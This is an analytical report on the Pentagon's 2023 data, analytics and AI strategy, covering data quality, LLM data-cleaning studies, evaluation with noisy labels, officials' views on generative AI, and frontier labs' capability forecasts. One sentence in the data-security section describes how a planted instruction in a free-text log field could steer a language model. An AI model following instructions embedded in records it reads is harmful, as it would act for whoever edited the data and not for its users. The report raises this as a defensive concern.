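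The claim that AI needs good data first fit object detectors reasonably well. A team could download a good algorithm for free, so the quality of its detector depended largely on the quality of its labels. The claim fit models like GPT-4 less well. Their basic methods were also widely known, but only a few companies had the money and computing power to train one, and the Pentagon's records played no part in what such a model could do when the Pentagon first received it.

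### A logical order

At the launch in November 2023, Martell told reporters that the pyramid showed a logical order, not a chronological one. Federal News Network and MeriTalk both reported that he also said, "If you do not have high quality data, AI is a fool's errand."

The two remarks are compatible if Martell was describing how the layers depend on each other rather than the order in which the department would build them. He had told the House committee in March that the department would work on all the layers at once. Asked whether it would wait for clean data before acting, he said no, and that it would "have to act on dirty data" in the meantime. His plan for the backlog was a rule he called "no new bad." New systems would have to produce good data from the start, and the department would write better data terms into old contracts as they came up for renewal. He agreed that this would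 be slow.

Still, acting on dirty data makes little sense if AI without good data is literally a fool's errand. Martell presumably meant that AI is less useful when the data is worse. That much milder claim allows for uses where poor records do little harm.

The strategy can be read either way on whether an office needs good data before it adopts AI. On page 9, it expects the department to improve its data "through use," because people who rely on a dashboard notice the mistakes in it. But page 12 says that customers "with clean, high-quality data can seek commercially available analytics and AI capabilities." A cautious program office could take that as a requirement to clean up its data before it looks for AI products.

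### How a model depends on its user's data

Suppose the supply command wants to predict which fuel pumps will fail. It has 50,000 records, each with a pump's age, mileage and climate and a label showing whether the pump failed within 90 days. A training program starts with arbitrary settings, predicts a label for each record, measures how far its predictions are from the actual labels, and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the program predicts well on records like those it trained on.

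This model learned about fuel pumps only from those records. If one depot logs routine replacements as failures, the model will predict failures there that never happen, because it has no other information about pumps to correct the mistake. The claim that AI needs good data first almost always holds for narrow models like this one.

Even here, the damage depends on the kind of error. If clerks mislabel one record in ten at random, about 90% of the pumps that fail are still labeled as failing, compared with about 10% of sound pumps. With enough records, the model can still learn to tell the two groups apart. Systematic errors, such as the depot's logging habit, do more damage because they form a pattern that the model can learn.

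A company trains an LLM before the supply command provides any records, so the model already has general knowledge of pumps, dates, spreadsheets and English. The command's records come in later, when someone pastes them into a request or connects the model to a database. Some jobs don't need the records at all, such as debugging software, which Hicks named at the launch as one use of generative AI.

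If a general model can also clean data, that partly reverses the pyramid's order, because the AI at the top would help build the base. Researchers had begun testing whether models could clean data more than a year before reviewers cleared the strategy.

### Language models as data cleaners

In *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?*, Narayan, Chami and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, on five kinds of data work. The tasks included spotting errors, filling in missing values, and deciding whether two records describe the same product. The researchers turned each record into a line of text and asked a plain question, such as whether product A and product B were the same. GPT-3 had no special training for these tasks. The researchers compared it with the best existing systems, most of which were built or trained for one task.

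Most of the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. A perfect F1 score is 100.

| Task and dataset | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, a few examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors, Hospital (F1) | 6.9 | 97.8 | 94.4 |
| Filling in missing values, Restaurant (accuracy) | 70.9 | 88.4 | 77.2 |
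| Matching products, Walmart-Amazon (F1) | 60.6 | 87.0 | 86.8 |
| Matching products, Amazon-Google (F1) | 54.3 | 63.5 | 75.6 |
| Matching database columns, Synthea (F1) | 0.5 | 45.2 | 38.5 |

"A few" means ten examples, or three for the database columns. With these examples, GPT-3 beat or equaled the specialized systems on most of the datasets, though it lost on three of the seven matching datasets.

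GPT-3's performance depended on carefully chosen examples. The researchers spent up to an hour on each task studying the model's mistakes on labeled records and writing examples to correct them. In a smaller comparison on the Walmart-Amazon data, choosing examples at random lowered the score from 88.9 to 65.2. Using GPT-3 therefore still required someone who knew what correct data looked like, but it took up to an hour of that person's time instead of thousands of labels.

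The jump from 6.9 to 97.8 on the Hospital data is less impressive than it looks. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 508 of the 509 errors in the public version of that table consisted of a letter or digit replaced by an "x." A model can learn that pattern from ten examples, but real maintenance logs contain more kinds of errors.

Yang and colleagues tested whether newer models repair a table by using the evidence in it or by recalling facts about the things it describes. They took public tables of hospitals, films and beers, each with known errors and a reference copy with the correct values. For each table, they built one version from fresh real records and two with invented names, one using English words and the other using meaningless syllables. The invented versions kept the errors in the same cells and changed only names and other identifying details.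 Eight LLMs then received the tables 20 rows at a time and returned corrections.

Some film records gave a range of years where the reference had a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, repaired 91 percent of these for real films. With the same ranges but invented film names, it repaired 18 percent when the names were made of English words and 13 percent when they were made of syllables. Picking the middle year of each range would have matched the reference in 167 of 190 cases, or 88 percent. So the model's repairs for real films had mostly relied on memorized release years.

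That comparison is a little unfair to the model, because its instructions did not explain that the reference required a single year, and a careful clerk might also have left the range unchanged. But the effect extended beyond film dates. When syllables replaced the real names and locations in the hospital table, three of the four commercial models' F1 scores on those entries fell by 0.59 to 0.72 (on a scale from 0 to 1). For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a gap remained even when it had labeled examples and was told where the errors were.

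The models showed no sign of having memorized the test tables row by row, but general knowledge of the hospital or film helped them. This matters for the Pentagon because its records cover both well-known and obscure subjects. A general model's training data includes a great deal about the F-35 and large bases, but nothing about the serial number of a pump in a motor pool. Internal records like that make up much of what the department needs to clean.

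A model's familiarity with a subject can also do harm. In another test, the researchers gave well-known films a different director in the table and then asked the models to clean it. Under ordinary instructions, the commercial models changed 68 to 100 percent of these entries to the real director. When the researchers told them explicitly to go by the table, the rate fell to between 0 and about 40 percent, depending on the model. The change might be welcome in a film database, but if a ship had moved to a new home port last month, it would replace a correct record with an outdated one. Yang and colleagues cite a related finding by Bodensohn and colleagues, whose models drifted toward the common database language SQL even when they had documentation for a different language, SIGNAL.

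Tools that worked on the whole table did better. One of them, TabClean, has a language model write a cleaning program instead of editing values directly. It kept its high scores on the hospital and beer tables after the names changed, because a full table contains repeated records and regular formats that show what a damaged value should have been. Pentagon databases often have that kind of repetition. General models can therefore do much of the cleaning if the data contains enough evidence and someone checks the repairs. That person should ask whether the cleaning process results "in data that can be trusted," a question already in the strategy's appendix.

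### Finding answers in a large database

A model can fail even with correct data if it doesn't understand how an organization has arranged that data. *Spider 2.0* (2024) is a benchmark that tests this with tasks like those a company's analysts face. The model receives a question in plain English and has to write the database query that answers it, using large and complicated databases, several dialects of SQL, and the project's own code and documentation. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, succeeded on 21.3 percent of the tasks.

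That score is from late 2024, so it doesn't show what models could do two years later. It does suggest that a strong model at the time, nearly a year after the strategy's launch, could not simply connect to an organization's databases and start answering questions. The strategy's "understandable" and "linked" goals address this difficulty, since people and models new to a database both need descriptions of its fields and of how its tables relate.

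Some early answers scored as failures on the benchmark may have been right. Its makers originally released each of the 632 tasks with a single reference query. As more teams submitted answers, the maintainers found that many tasks had several valid queries that gave different correct results, and they kept revising the scoring, according to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026). A question about "last year's customers," for instance, has one answer for the calendar year and another for the fiscal year.

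### When the records used for testing are wrong

Spider's maintainers could debate each answer and correct the scoring. A military tester usually has only the department's records to score against, so errors in those records make the scoring less accurate.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 fuel pumps will fail. Clerks have mislabeled 10 percent of the records at random, 10 for pumps that will fail and 90 for pumps that won't.

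| | Record shows failure | Record shows no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump really failed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Pump was really sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Now suppose a model predicts perfectly and flags exactly the 100 pumps that fail. The tester compares its flags with the records:

- Precision is 90 ÷ 100, or 90 percent, because the records confirm 90 of the model's 100 flags.
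- Recall is 90 ÷ 180, or 50 percent, because the records contain 180 supposed failures and the model flagged only 90 of them.

The tester would conclude that the model misses half of all failures. In fact it misses none.

If a share *p* of the pumps really fail and a share *e* of the records are wrong at random, a perfect model scored against those records has a precision of 1 − *e* and a recall of *p*(1 − *e*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*]. Recall is 50 percent whenever the error rate equals the failure rate. If 1 percent of pumps fail and 10 percent of records are wrong, recall falls to about 8 percent. If 10 percent of pumps fail and 1 percent of records are wrong, it is about 92 percent. Dangerous failures tend to be rare, so testing whether a model can predict them requires records with an error rate far below the failure rate.

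Bad records also make differences between products harder to see. A weaker model that catches 80 of the 100 failures with no false alarms would have an expected measured recall of 72 ÷ 180, or 40 percent. The measured gap between the two models is therefore 10 points instead of the real 20. The strategy calls for vendors to compete on model performance, but a department with poor records could easily pick the wrong vendor.

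Unlike random errors, systematic errors in reference data can give a higher score to a method that reproduces them. Yang and colleagues found an example in Rayyan, a public table of medical articles. A spreadsheet had silently converted some dates and other values in the reference copy. One repair matched the record in PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, but earned no credit because the reference was wrong. Of the 461 repairs that did earn TabClean credit, 434 (94 percent) merely reproduced the spreadsheet's treatment of dates. Similarly, a model trained on the records of the depot that logs replacements as failures would score better against those records than an accurate model would.

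This is true however the model learned to make its predictions. Testing a general model that has never seen the supply command's data still requires trustworthy records. In one respect the need grows as models improve, because errors in the records cause a larger share of the disagreements between model and record. But those disagreements also help locate the errors. The perfect model and the records differ on 100 pumps, so a mechanic could find every bad label by inspecting those 100 instead of all 1,000.

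### The premise under narrow and general AI

Much of the premise assumes narrow models. Martell's plan for the department to own the labels makes most sense if each task needs its own model, trained on thousands of examples. The same is true of his view that data decides who leads in AI once algorithms are free, and of the sentence on page 12 that seems to make clean data a condition for buying. The pyramid places the limits of AI in the department's own data, analytics and procedures. It has no layer for what a model can do, so a much more capable model would change nothing in the diagram. This supports the enabling-tool reading only moderately, because an office that expected general capability would still have had to do most of the same data work, and a pyramid drawn for managers was bound to leave things out.

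Any kind of AI needs access to data. At the launch, Martell said the department's biggest challenge in connecting its forces was data locked in contractors' silos. A general model can't read that data any more than a dashboard can. His solution was a common data layer on which any vendor's application could run. The CDAO told the House committee that a prototype would be ready by the end of May 2023 for a military experiment that summer. The design doesn't require applications to be narrow, so a general model could use the layer as soon as the department allowed it to connect.

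Verification still matters, for the reasons in the fuel pump example, and so does the assurance process that supports the top of the pyramid, but both take more work for a general model. Testers can check a pump forecaster against one set of records, but for a model that drafts orders, answers database questions and writes code, they need trustworthy answers to check against for each use.

Security probably matters more with general models. A forecaster trained on pump records handles only those, but a general assistant connected to many databases can combine individually harmless facts, such as fuel deliveries, leave dates and ship repairs, into something sensitive. The strategy touches on this risk when it calls for components to review their policies on "data aggregation and classification," and its appendix includes a question about whether data is safe from poisoning and tampering. Language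 models add a way to tamper that the strategy does not mention. They read free-text fields as well as numbers, so someone who can edit a remark in a maintenance log may be able to plant an instruction that the model follows.

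## What Pentagon officials said and did about generative AI in 2023 and 2024

The strategy never mentions language models, but the officials responsible for it discussed them publicly before and after its release. Martell and Hicks gave speeches, testified to Congress, answered reporters' questions and set up a task force. These statements and actions help to show what they expected of generative AI, though some are better evidence than others. Written testimony tends to state agreed policy because the department clears it in advance. Answers to live questions are franker, but speakers still adapt them to their audience. Decisions about staff, money and time are the best evidence of priorities because these resources are limited.

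### Martell's fear in May 2023

In early May 2023, about eight weeks before reviewers cleared the strategy, someone at a defense technology conference in Baltimore asked Martell what he thought of generative AI. "Yeah, I'm scared to death," he answered, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer 'scared to death'* (2023).

He feared that people would believe ChatGPT's false output. He said its makers had trained it to write fluently and with authority, so readers trusted it even when it was wrong, which made it a "perfect tool for disinformation." He also worried that the department's staff would rely on it too much, since its makers hadn't built in the right safeguards and users had no good way to check its answers.

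Both of Martell's fears depend on a model sounding more reliable than it is, though the headline alone might suggest that he feared very powerful AI. Producing disinformation does take some ability, since the model has to write persuasively, but neither report of his remarks has him describing a machine that could do a planning staff's work or escape its operators' control.

Martell's audience may also have influenced what he said. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's AI Chief Is 'Scared to Death' of ChatGPT* describes a room full of software vendors, many of them selling AI products. Martell urged them to work on tools that detect machine-written content instead of only selling tools that generate it.

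Leaders of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's networks, were more enthusiastic. Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, its director, had opened his own speech the day before with an AI clone of his voice. He called generative AI "probably one of the most disruptive technologies" in a very long time and told reporters he wasn't scared of it. Stephen Wallace, the agency's chief technology officer, wanted to try it for back-office work, drafting contracts and labeling data.

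Wallace and Martell disagreed about data labeling. Martell said that AI tools for labeling "just don't work" and argued for human experts, as he had to Congress in March. But the DISA officials also regarded AI as an enabling tool. Wallace hoped it would "augment our teams," and his examples were all existing office tasks. The two sides differed over how far to trust AI, but neither predicted that it would take over whole jobs.

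### Task Force Lima

Hicks set up Task Force Lima on 10 August 2023, 44 days after reviewers cleared the strategy. In the Department of Defense memorandum that announced it, she gave the group five jobs:

- speed up promising generative AI projects
- connect scattered research efforts across the department
- evaluate possible uses
- educate staff and encourage responsible use
- coordinate with other agencies, allies, universities, civil society and companies

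The CDAO led the task force, and its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate chaired the meetings. Five other offices had major roles, covering policy, research, purchasing, intelligence and information technology. The memorandum sets no end date and includes no budget, although it refers to an attached charter for governance details.

In the announcement, which Seapower carried, Hicks spoke of "the transformative power of generative AI." The office called the models "powerful tools" in its news post (CDAO, 2023). These phrases are too general to show how capable she expected the models to become, since officials have also called email and satellite navigation transformative.

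Her decision to create the task force is better evidence. Under the strategy's agile approach, a command could have tried a language model like any other software and improved it through feedback. Hicks evidently thought that this one kind of AI also needed central attention. She gave the task force a way to bring problems to senior officials, through a council on responsible AI, then the CDAO Council, and then a group that she led, so it could have reported a surprising new model without waiting for the strategy's yearly review. But organizations also set up task forces when a subject is in the news, and ChatGPT was getting heavy coverage in the summer of 2023.

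Under the memorandum, the task force was to evaluate uses across "Doctrine, Organization, Training, Materiel, Leadership, Personnel, Facilities, and Policy." This is the Pentagon's standard checklist for working out what else must change when the forces adopt something new. Under "organization" and "personnel," the task force could have asked whether a planning staff would need fewer people, which the strategy's workforce goal doesn't address. But officials use the same checklist for a new radio, so its use here doesn't show that they expected generative AI to require unusual changes.

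### Martell's statement to Congress in September

Five weeks after Hicks created Task Force Lima, Martell submitted written testimony to a House Oversight subcommittee for a hearing on how federal agencies use AI. His *Statement for the Record* (Martell, 2023) lists five initiatives at the CDAO: better data, performance metrics, shared tools for building AI, a data layer to connect the forces, and digital talent. It does not mention generative AI, language models or the task force.

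This omission is more informative than the strategy's because the task force already existed, Martell's office ran it, and the subcommittee had asked about exactly this kind of activity. Several offices may have agreed on the wording weeks earlier, which would partly explain the omission. Even so, it suggests that generative AI was still secondary to the five main initiatives.

In the statement, Martell also wrote that AI is "not a singular, monolithic technology" but a collection of separate applications. His everyday examples were talking to a phone, shopping suggestions, matching passengers with drivers and ranking search results. His military examples included recognizing objects in images, searching the department's policies and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. He explained that each application has its own algorithms, measures of success and training data.

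Martell's description was true of most AI the military used in 2023, but GPT-4 was already an exception. Someone who used the description to plan for the next few years would have expected many narrow tools. The description fits the strategy's adopt-buy-create order, which also starts from a single problem.

### The launch briefing and the missing term

At the strategy's launch, Hicks said it took account of recent advances in "federated environments, decentralized data management, generative AI and more," as Federal News Network and DefenseScoop both reported. The strategy does cover the first two. Page 4 describes new commercial tools for federated environments, which are computing systems that different organizations run separately but can connect. According to the strategy, these tools enable "more effective, decentralized data management, and analytics and AI development."

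Hicks's list follows the order of that sentence, with "generative AI" in place of "AI development." Whoever prepared her remarks may have started from page 4 and updated the last item for a November audience. This is a guess, but it would explain why she mentioned generative AI when the strategy never does.

Elsewhere in her remarks, she said that most commercial LLM systems "aren't yet" mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. Those principles require AI to be reliable and traceable, among other things, and a model that invents a source meets neither requirement. The word "yet" suggests that she expected the systems to improve, but she didn't say when or by how much.

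Martell told reporters the same day, "This is not a capability development strategy." He was using "capability" in the Pentagon's sense and meant that the strategy doesn't choose military systems to build. He wasn't commenting on how capable AI would become.

Martell also gave a practical reason for leaving products out. In 2018 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had planned to build a central pipeline for developing machine learning models. Martell thought this made sense at the time, because even industry hadn't worked out how to sell one. By 2022 every major vendor sold one, so the department no longer needed its own.

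### Why the strategy left generative AI out

The early clearance date explains why the strategy doesn't mention Task Force Lima, but it doesn't explain the omission of language models, since Martell had already discussed ChatGPT publicly in May. The offices involved may have had too little time to agree on a generative AI policy, but adding a sentence that acknowledged the technology would have taken much less time.

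A second possibility is that the drafters deliberately avoided naming technologies. In *Statement for the Record*, Martell (2024) told the House Armed Services Committee that the strategy prepares the department to adopt "whatever new data- and AI-enabled technology has disrupted the industry." He said this nine months after the clearance, when it was also a convenient defense of the omission. But the strategy doesn't name machine learning either, which supports his account.

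Officials may also have intended to handle generative AI separately. At the launch, Hicks presented Task Force Lima as the department's response to the risks and benefits of LLMs. The task force can explain the June text only if officials were already planning it then. It more easily explains why nobody reopened the text between August and November, because another group was responsible for the subject by then.

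Most likely, the drafters wrote a strategy that named no techniques, reviewers cleared it in June, and the task force then removed much of the pressure to revise it. Drafters who named no techniques would have left out language models whether they expected the models to stall or to match skilled staff within three years. Martell's own descriptions of AI are therefore better evidence of what his office assumed than the omission is.

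### "Counting the past to predict the future"

In an interview for SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A* later in 2023, Martell said that AI is really just "counting the past to predict the future" and that he didn't think the modern wave was any different. He also had doubts about commercial language models, which he said "are definitely not constrained to tell the truth."

This is a roughly accurate description of how developers train a language model, which learns from existing text to predict what comes next. But it leaves open what the model can do. Predicting the next line of a computer program well requires something that works like an understanding of the program, and a system that predicts well enough can write useful software.

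Martell applied his definition when he told the House committee in March 2024 that models trained before a war will drift once the fighting starts, so the department has to keep measuring their performance. Drift is a serious problem for a system that recognizes vehicles in images, because an enemy can repaint or replace the vehicles. An LLM has the same weakness, but it is less severe in some jobs because a user can describe the new situation in the prompt. The strategy's emphasis on measurement makes sense for both kinds of system. Martell's conviction that nothing fundamental had changed is harder to defend, given the range of tasks GPT-4 could do.

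### More than 180 proposed uses

Hicks said that by the launch, the department had found over 180 uses where generative AI "could add value for us with oversight." Her examples were debugging and developing software, analyzing battle damage, and summarizing texts in a way people could verify. Martell mentioned more than 160 uses in his interview. He suggested that first drafts and some kinds of information retrieval might be low-risk, but stressed that he wasn't setting policy.

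The table adds the tasks that Wallace had proposed in May. The last column gives a plausible way to check each kind of output.

| Proposed use | Who proposed it | How a person could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging software | Hicks, Martell | Compile the program and test it |
| First drafts of documents | Martell | Edit the draft |
| Finding or summarizing information | Hicks, Martell | Compare the answer with its source |
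| Analyzing battle damage | Hicks | Have an analyst examine the imagery |
| Drafting contracts | Wallace | Have a contracting officer read the terms |
| Labeling data | Wallace | Have an expert relabel a sample |

All six are tasks that people in the department already did, and Hicks's phrase "with oversight" meant that a person remained responsible for the result. By the tests in the first section's table, this is strong evidence for the enabling-tool reading of what officials wanted in 2023. It is weaker evidence of what they expected later, because an office asked for uses of current software will tend to list things that the software can already nearly do.

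Martell's rule was to use generative AI where people can easily check its output. To see when this saves time, suppose a person needs *D* hours to do a task unaided and *C* hours to check the AI's version. The AI is right with probability *p*, the check catches every error, and the person redoes the task whenever the AI is wrong. The expected time with AI is *C* + (1 − *p*)*D*, which is less than *D* only if *C* is less than *pD*.

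If a memo takes an analyst two hours to write and an AI gets it right 60 percent of the time, a half-hour check brings the expected total to 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3 hours, saving 42 minutes. If checking means rereading all the intelligence behind the memo and takes 1.8 hours, the expected total is 2.6 hours, which is longer than writing the memo without AI. Using AI for battle damage analysis might save or waste time, depending on whether the analyst can confirm its answer quickly.

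Better models raise *p*, but even a perfect model saves only *D* − *C* hours while someone checks everything. The largest savings come when people trust the model enough to stop checking, so Martell's insistence on checking limits how much the department could gain from general capability. He could hold this view and still expect models to improve quickly, so the rule isn't enough to infer his forecast.

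### Where Hicks put her attention

Hicks met a group of defense reporters on 21 November 2023, less than three weeks after the launch. The 23-page transcript (Defense Writers Group, 2023) covers the budget, Israel, Ukraine, sexual assault prevention and, above all, Replicator, her initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Neither she nor any reporter raised generative AI.

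Replicator better illustrates the AI that Hicks was spending her own time on. She expected it to use less than half a percent of the defense budget and to draw on programs the services already had. A reporter told her that one maker of autonomous boats could immediately get 500 of them to follow a formation but was far from the complex group behavior the military wanted. Hicks replied that software improves faster than hardware and that developers, users and intelligence staff should refine it together in exercises. This approach applied the strategy's agile method to machines with a specific job and a deadline of about two years.

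AFCEA reported a planned Pentagon budget of $1.8 billion for AI and machine learning in the coming fiscal year, but that total doesn't show how much would go to generative AI.

### Martell's last hearing

Martell testified on 22 March 2024, shortly before he left the department. In his written statement, he said the "mainstream explosion of LLMs" had demanded considerable agility from his office. His spoken answers, in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), are the most detailed record of his views on what these models could do.

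Representative Matt Gaetz asked about a report that ChatGPT had performed well as a commander's assistant in scenarios from the video game *StarCraft II*. Martell replied that generative AI would work best at "helping experts be better experts." He thought it dangerous for novices to use it in place of experts, because they would struggle to tell whether its answers were right.

Gaetz objected that he had seen many novices perform like experts with these models. He also described using Anthropic's model Claude to look for ChatGPT's errors, and ChatGPT to look for Claude's. If this works, it weakens Martell's argument, because a second model makes checking easier. The method works less well when both models make the same mistake, which is quite possible if they learned from similar text. Martell accepted AI wherever people could easily check the output, and called it an open question whether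 developers would ever eliminate false answers.

Representative Richard McCormick then asked how the department could keep up with AI's exponential progress. Martell said it was the most exciting time of his 30-year career and called himself "very bullish." But he doubted that the science supported the marketing, and he said it was "way-overhyped" to claim that AI would reason for people and let the department "do away with brains." He was pleased that the hype seemed to be fading.

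These remarks are the best evidence that the strategy's chief sponsor thought of AI as an enabling tool, because he rejected the idea of a general reasoner when a congressman gave him a chance to take it seriously. They are limited as evidence because he was mainly attacking vendors' claims about their existing products, and he was speaking nine months after the strategy was cleared. But they agree with his statements of May and September 2023, so he probably held much the same view while his office was drafting the strategy.

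Martell also described a "maturity model" that Task Force Lima was building for LLMs. He compared it to the five-level scale for self-driving cars, on which companies had claimed Level 5 while mostly achieving Level 3. The CDAO had asked industry to comment on such scales at a symposium in February. That same month, Martell said that the military had failed to explain its AI problems fully to companies, according to The Washington Times (2024).

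A scale like this could have given the strategy the capability trigger it lacks. For example, the department might have decided to review its staffing plans once a model reached Level 4 at routine planning. Martell had the narrower purpose of judging whether a model was ready for a particular use.

### Statements about the future

None of these records contains a prediction about whether AGI will be achieved, or a date by which AI would reach a particular level of ability. The only deadline in the launch coverage was for the department. Hicks told DefenseScoop that the strategy was "a key piece" of becoming "AI-ready" by 2025, a goal outside experts had urged the military to adopt.

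John Sherman, the department's chief information officer, came closest to making a forecast. Answering a written question after the March 2024 hearing, he wrote, without giving a date, that current AI projects were "still primarily narrow but one day, will shift to that next level of intensity." AI researchers commonly contrast "narrow" with "general," so Sherman may have been alluding to general capability. But the question was about the cost of computing, and "intensity" could mean that future projects would need more computing.

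Skinner's written answer was more concrete. He said that generative AI in particular was driving up the department's need for computing power, that the existing supply was insufficient, and that officials were trying to define what they would need in five years. At least some officials were therefore considering demand several years ahead, even though they published no forecast of what the models would be able to do. The strategy's short software cycles don't address slow decisions like how much computing power to acquire.

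The lack of public predictions is weak evidence that officials had none. The committee moved to a classified session after less than an hour, and reporters rarely asked about the long term. Officials also had little to gain from predicting AGI in public, since being wrong in either direction would have been embarrassing. Martell's criticism of hype is stronger evidence of what he thought, because he volunteered it.

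### How Task Force Lima ended

The task force lasted about 16 months. In August 2024, Dahlgren's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* reported that the task force's final strategy was due in early 2025. In December 2024, the CDAO recommended closing the task force, and the department announced the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. The CDAO ran the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit to speed up adoption of generative AI.

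CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) describes widespread opportunities in military operations and office work that would take experiments to realize. It lists invented facts, poor explainability, security weaknesses and immature testing methods as reasons for caution, but adds that the models' abilities and limits "are changing rapidly." It doesn't predict where those changes would lead or mention the maturity model.

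The summary concludes that the future of generative AI in the department depends on "sufficient technical talent and computational resources." Even the most advanced trials were short of computing power. Data quality is not among the key findings, though a short summary can't cover everything, and the trials may have used documents that were already in good order. Still, after 16 months of work on language models, the CDAO put people and computing power ahead of data, which had come first in the strategy's pyramid.

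The task force also found that purchasing rules designed for hardware were slowing the adoption of generative AI, and that security threats were changing faster than the department could approve software. It urged the department to license frontier models and expand its own experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, so that staff wouldn't paste sensitive information into public services.

The CDAO proposed dividing the remaining work into eight tasks and serving as the lead office for all of them. One task was to "establish proactive outreach and monitoring" of advances in industry and academia. The strategy had not assigned that job to anyone in its feedback loop, and the wording of the task suggests that the department still had no regular way of doing it two years after ChatGPT's release.

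## What the frontier labs predicted in 2023

Pentagon officials published no forecast of what AI would be able to do, but the leading frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) did. Between March and October 2023, the labs and their leaders made seven prominent statements about how capable AI might become and how soon. Three came before Pentagon reviewers cleared the strategy on 27 June, so its drafters could have read them. The other four came between then and 2 November, when Hicks unveiled the strategy, so officials could still have reopened the text in response.

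### Three statements before the clearance

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023) on 8 March, the day before Martell showed his hierarchy to the House committee. It predicts that AI will become far more capable within ten years and may equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. The company's founders had helped establish "scaling laws," which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Training one still cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope, so Anthropic saw plenty of room for growth.

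Anthropic also noted that in 2019 it had seemed possible that models would get stuck on logical reasoning, or on handling images as well as text. By 2023 most of its staff thought models had passed both obstacles. The company admitted that its own work might have biased it and that its whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded", but it rated the picture "more likely than not" and asked policymakers, among others, to plan seriously for it.

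On 2 May, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a Wall Street Journal conference that he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years." He thought AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). Bove describes AGI as a machine that understands the world at least as well as a person does, but doesn't report a definition from Hassabis.

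On 22 May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, in which they called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, possibly by limiting how fast AI's abilities grow each year. They also wanted an international authority to inspect the most powerful systems, as one already does for nuclear facilities.

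The three founders thought the risks of existing models were comparable to those of other internet technologies. They were, if anything, more relaxed than Martell, who said that same month that he was scared of ChatGPT. They differed from the strategy mainly on later models. They wrote that because such systems might threaten human survival, "we can't just be reactive," whereas the strategy's agile approach relies on users' feedback and is mostly reactive.

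### Four more before the launch

On 5 July, eight days after the clearance, OpenAI announced a research team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The two wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence "seems far off now" but could arrive before the end of the decade. They gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. They planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work.

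Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether language models could help someone carry out a biological attack. He said that some of the necessary knowledge isn't in textbooks or on Google, and that models could supply part of it, but "incompletely and unreliably." He saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of it in two or three years, unless developers added safeguards.

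He also predicted that by then AI might help produce extraordinary insights across much of science and engineering. He advised the senators to write policy for the technology that would exist two or three years later, which might be "radically different."

In the August podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei replied that in two or three years, a person might talk to a model for an hour and find it much like a generally well-educated human. He added that such models might still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. Asked whether people worried too much about biological misuse, he said the risk wasn't certain and "could be 50-50."

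Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, made the most precise forecast on 26 October, a week before the strategy's launch. He gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, and joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. By AGI he meant a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, according to Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

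| Date in 2023 | Speaker | Capability | Time given | Confidence | Audience | Strategy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Anthropic | Human level or better at most intellectual tasks | Next decade | "Possibly"; overall picture "more likely than not" | Public, researchers, policymakers | Not yet cleared |
| 2 May | Hassabis | AGI | A few years, maybe within ten | "Could" | Business conference | Not yet cleared |
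| 22 May | OpenAI | Above expert skill in most domains | Within ten years | "Conceivable" | Public and governments | Not yet cleared |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Superintelligence | This decade | "Could" | AI researchers it hoped to hire | Cleared, unpublished |
| 25 July | Amodei | Supplying all the missing knowledge for a biological attack | Two to three years | "Substantial risk" without safeguards | Senators | Cleared, unpublished |
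| August | Amodei | An hour's talk like that of an educated person | Two to three years | "Could" | Podcast listeners | Cleared, unpublished |
| 26 October | Legg | AGI | By 2028 | 50 percent | Podcast listeners | Cleared, unpublished |

### Superintelligence, AGI and an hour's conversation

Only Hassabis and Legg predicted AGI by name, and a planner would need to respond differently to each capability listed. Summarizing the table as a prediction that AGI would arrive within ten years would therefore be misleading.

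AGI, as Legg defines it, has to handle the range of mental work that people typically do, but it doesn't have to do any of it as well as a specialist. An Army supply command with such a system would probably need fewer clerks but could still rely on its best logisticians for the hardest problems.

Expert-level skill in most domains is a higher standard, because the system would outperform those logisticians too. OpenAI's May statement also predicts that AI will do as much work as one of the largest corporations. That would require both a good enough system and enough computing power to run many copies of it.

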